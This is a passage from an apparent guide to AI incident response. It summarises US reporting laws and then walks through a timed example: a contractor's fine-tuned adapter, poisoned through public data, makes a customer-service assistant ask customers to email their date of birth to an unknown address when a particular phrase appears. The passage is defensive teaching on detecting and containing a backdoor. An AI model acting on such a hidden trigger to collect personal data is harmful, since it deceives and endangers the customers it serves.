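The United States has no general law like Article 20, so duties depend on the harm and the organisation. Every state requires organisations to notify residents after certain thefts of personal data. Under a 2023 Securities and Exchange Commission rule, listed companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding it is material. Since May 2026, the Take It Down Act has given platforms that host users' content 48 hours from a valid request to remove intimate images published without consent. California's SB 53 requires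 only developers of models far larger than the company's to report critical safety incidents.

### A timed example: the company's adapter fails a new test

Suppose the adapter has been in production for 40 days and answers 10,000 messages a day. The company extends its list of probe phrases from 200 to 260 and tries each new phrase with 50 customer questions. With one of the new phrases, the assistant asks customers to email their date of birth to an unknown address. The reply filter removes unlisted web addresses and phone numbers, but nobody had thought to include email addresses.

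| Time | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 09:00 | The run of 3,000 replies ends | One phrase produces the request in 46 of 50 replies |
| 09:10 | An engineer checks the hashes, blocks new loads of version 5be17c04a9f3 and cuts off order lookups | Files match the manifest |
| 09:25 | The engineer repeats the 50 questions with new random settings, with and without the adapter | 47 of 50 with the adapter, none without it |
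| 09:35 | A program searches the prepared answers for unlisted email addresses, because the adapter wrote some of them | None found |
| 09:40 | The company stops the assistant; prepared answers and human agents take over | No customer can reach the adapter |
| 10:35 | The 60 new phrases finish running on the base model alone | No trigger found with these phrases |
| 10:50 | The head of security approves the base model, but only to draft replies for staff | Service resumes more slowly |
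| 12:00 | Staff search 400,000 past replies for the email address | Nine customers received it |
| 14:00 | The company warns the nine customers and sends the phrase and hashes to the contractor | Two customers had sent their details |
| 17:00 | Staff trace derived versions | They find and block one merged copy from a speed test |

The company lost about an hour because it hadn't tested its fallback on the new phrases. If it had tested both configurations together, it could have switched to the fallback at 09:40.

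The incident involving the two customers' details may be a personal data breach, so lawyers start work on Monday afternoon. If the GDPR applies and its 72-hour reporting deadline runs from confirmation at 09:25, a report is due by 09:25 on Thursday. The assistant runs only on the company's website, so the lawyers conclude that the Cyber Resilience Act's 24-hour deadline doesn't apply.

On Tuesday, staff add email addresses to the filter and search the old replies for other requests for personal details. They find none, although the search could miss unusually worded requests. They move the adapter's files to restricted storage and mark its record "withdrawn", with the reason, the test version and the time.

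By Wednesday the contractor has found the phrase in 60 examples from a public dataset. It warns two other clients whose adapters used the same data, removes the examples and trains a replacement from the base model instead of continuing from the failed adapter. When the replacement arrives two weeks later, the company gives it a new manifest and marks it "held for screening".
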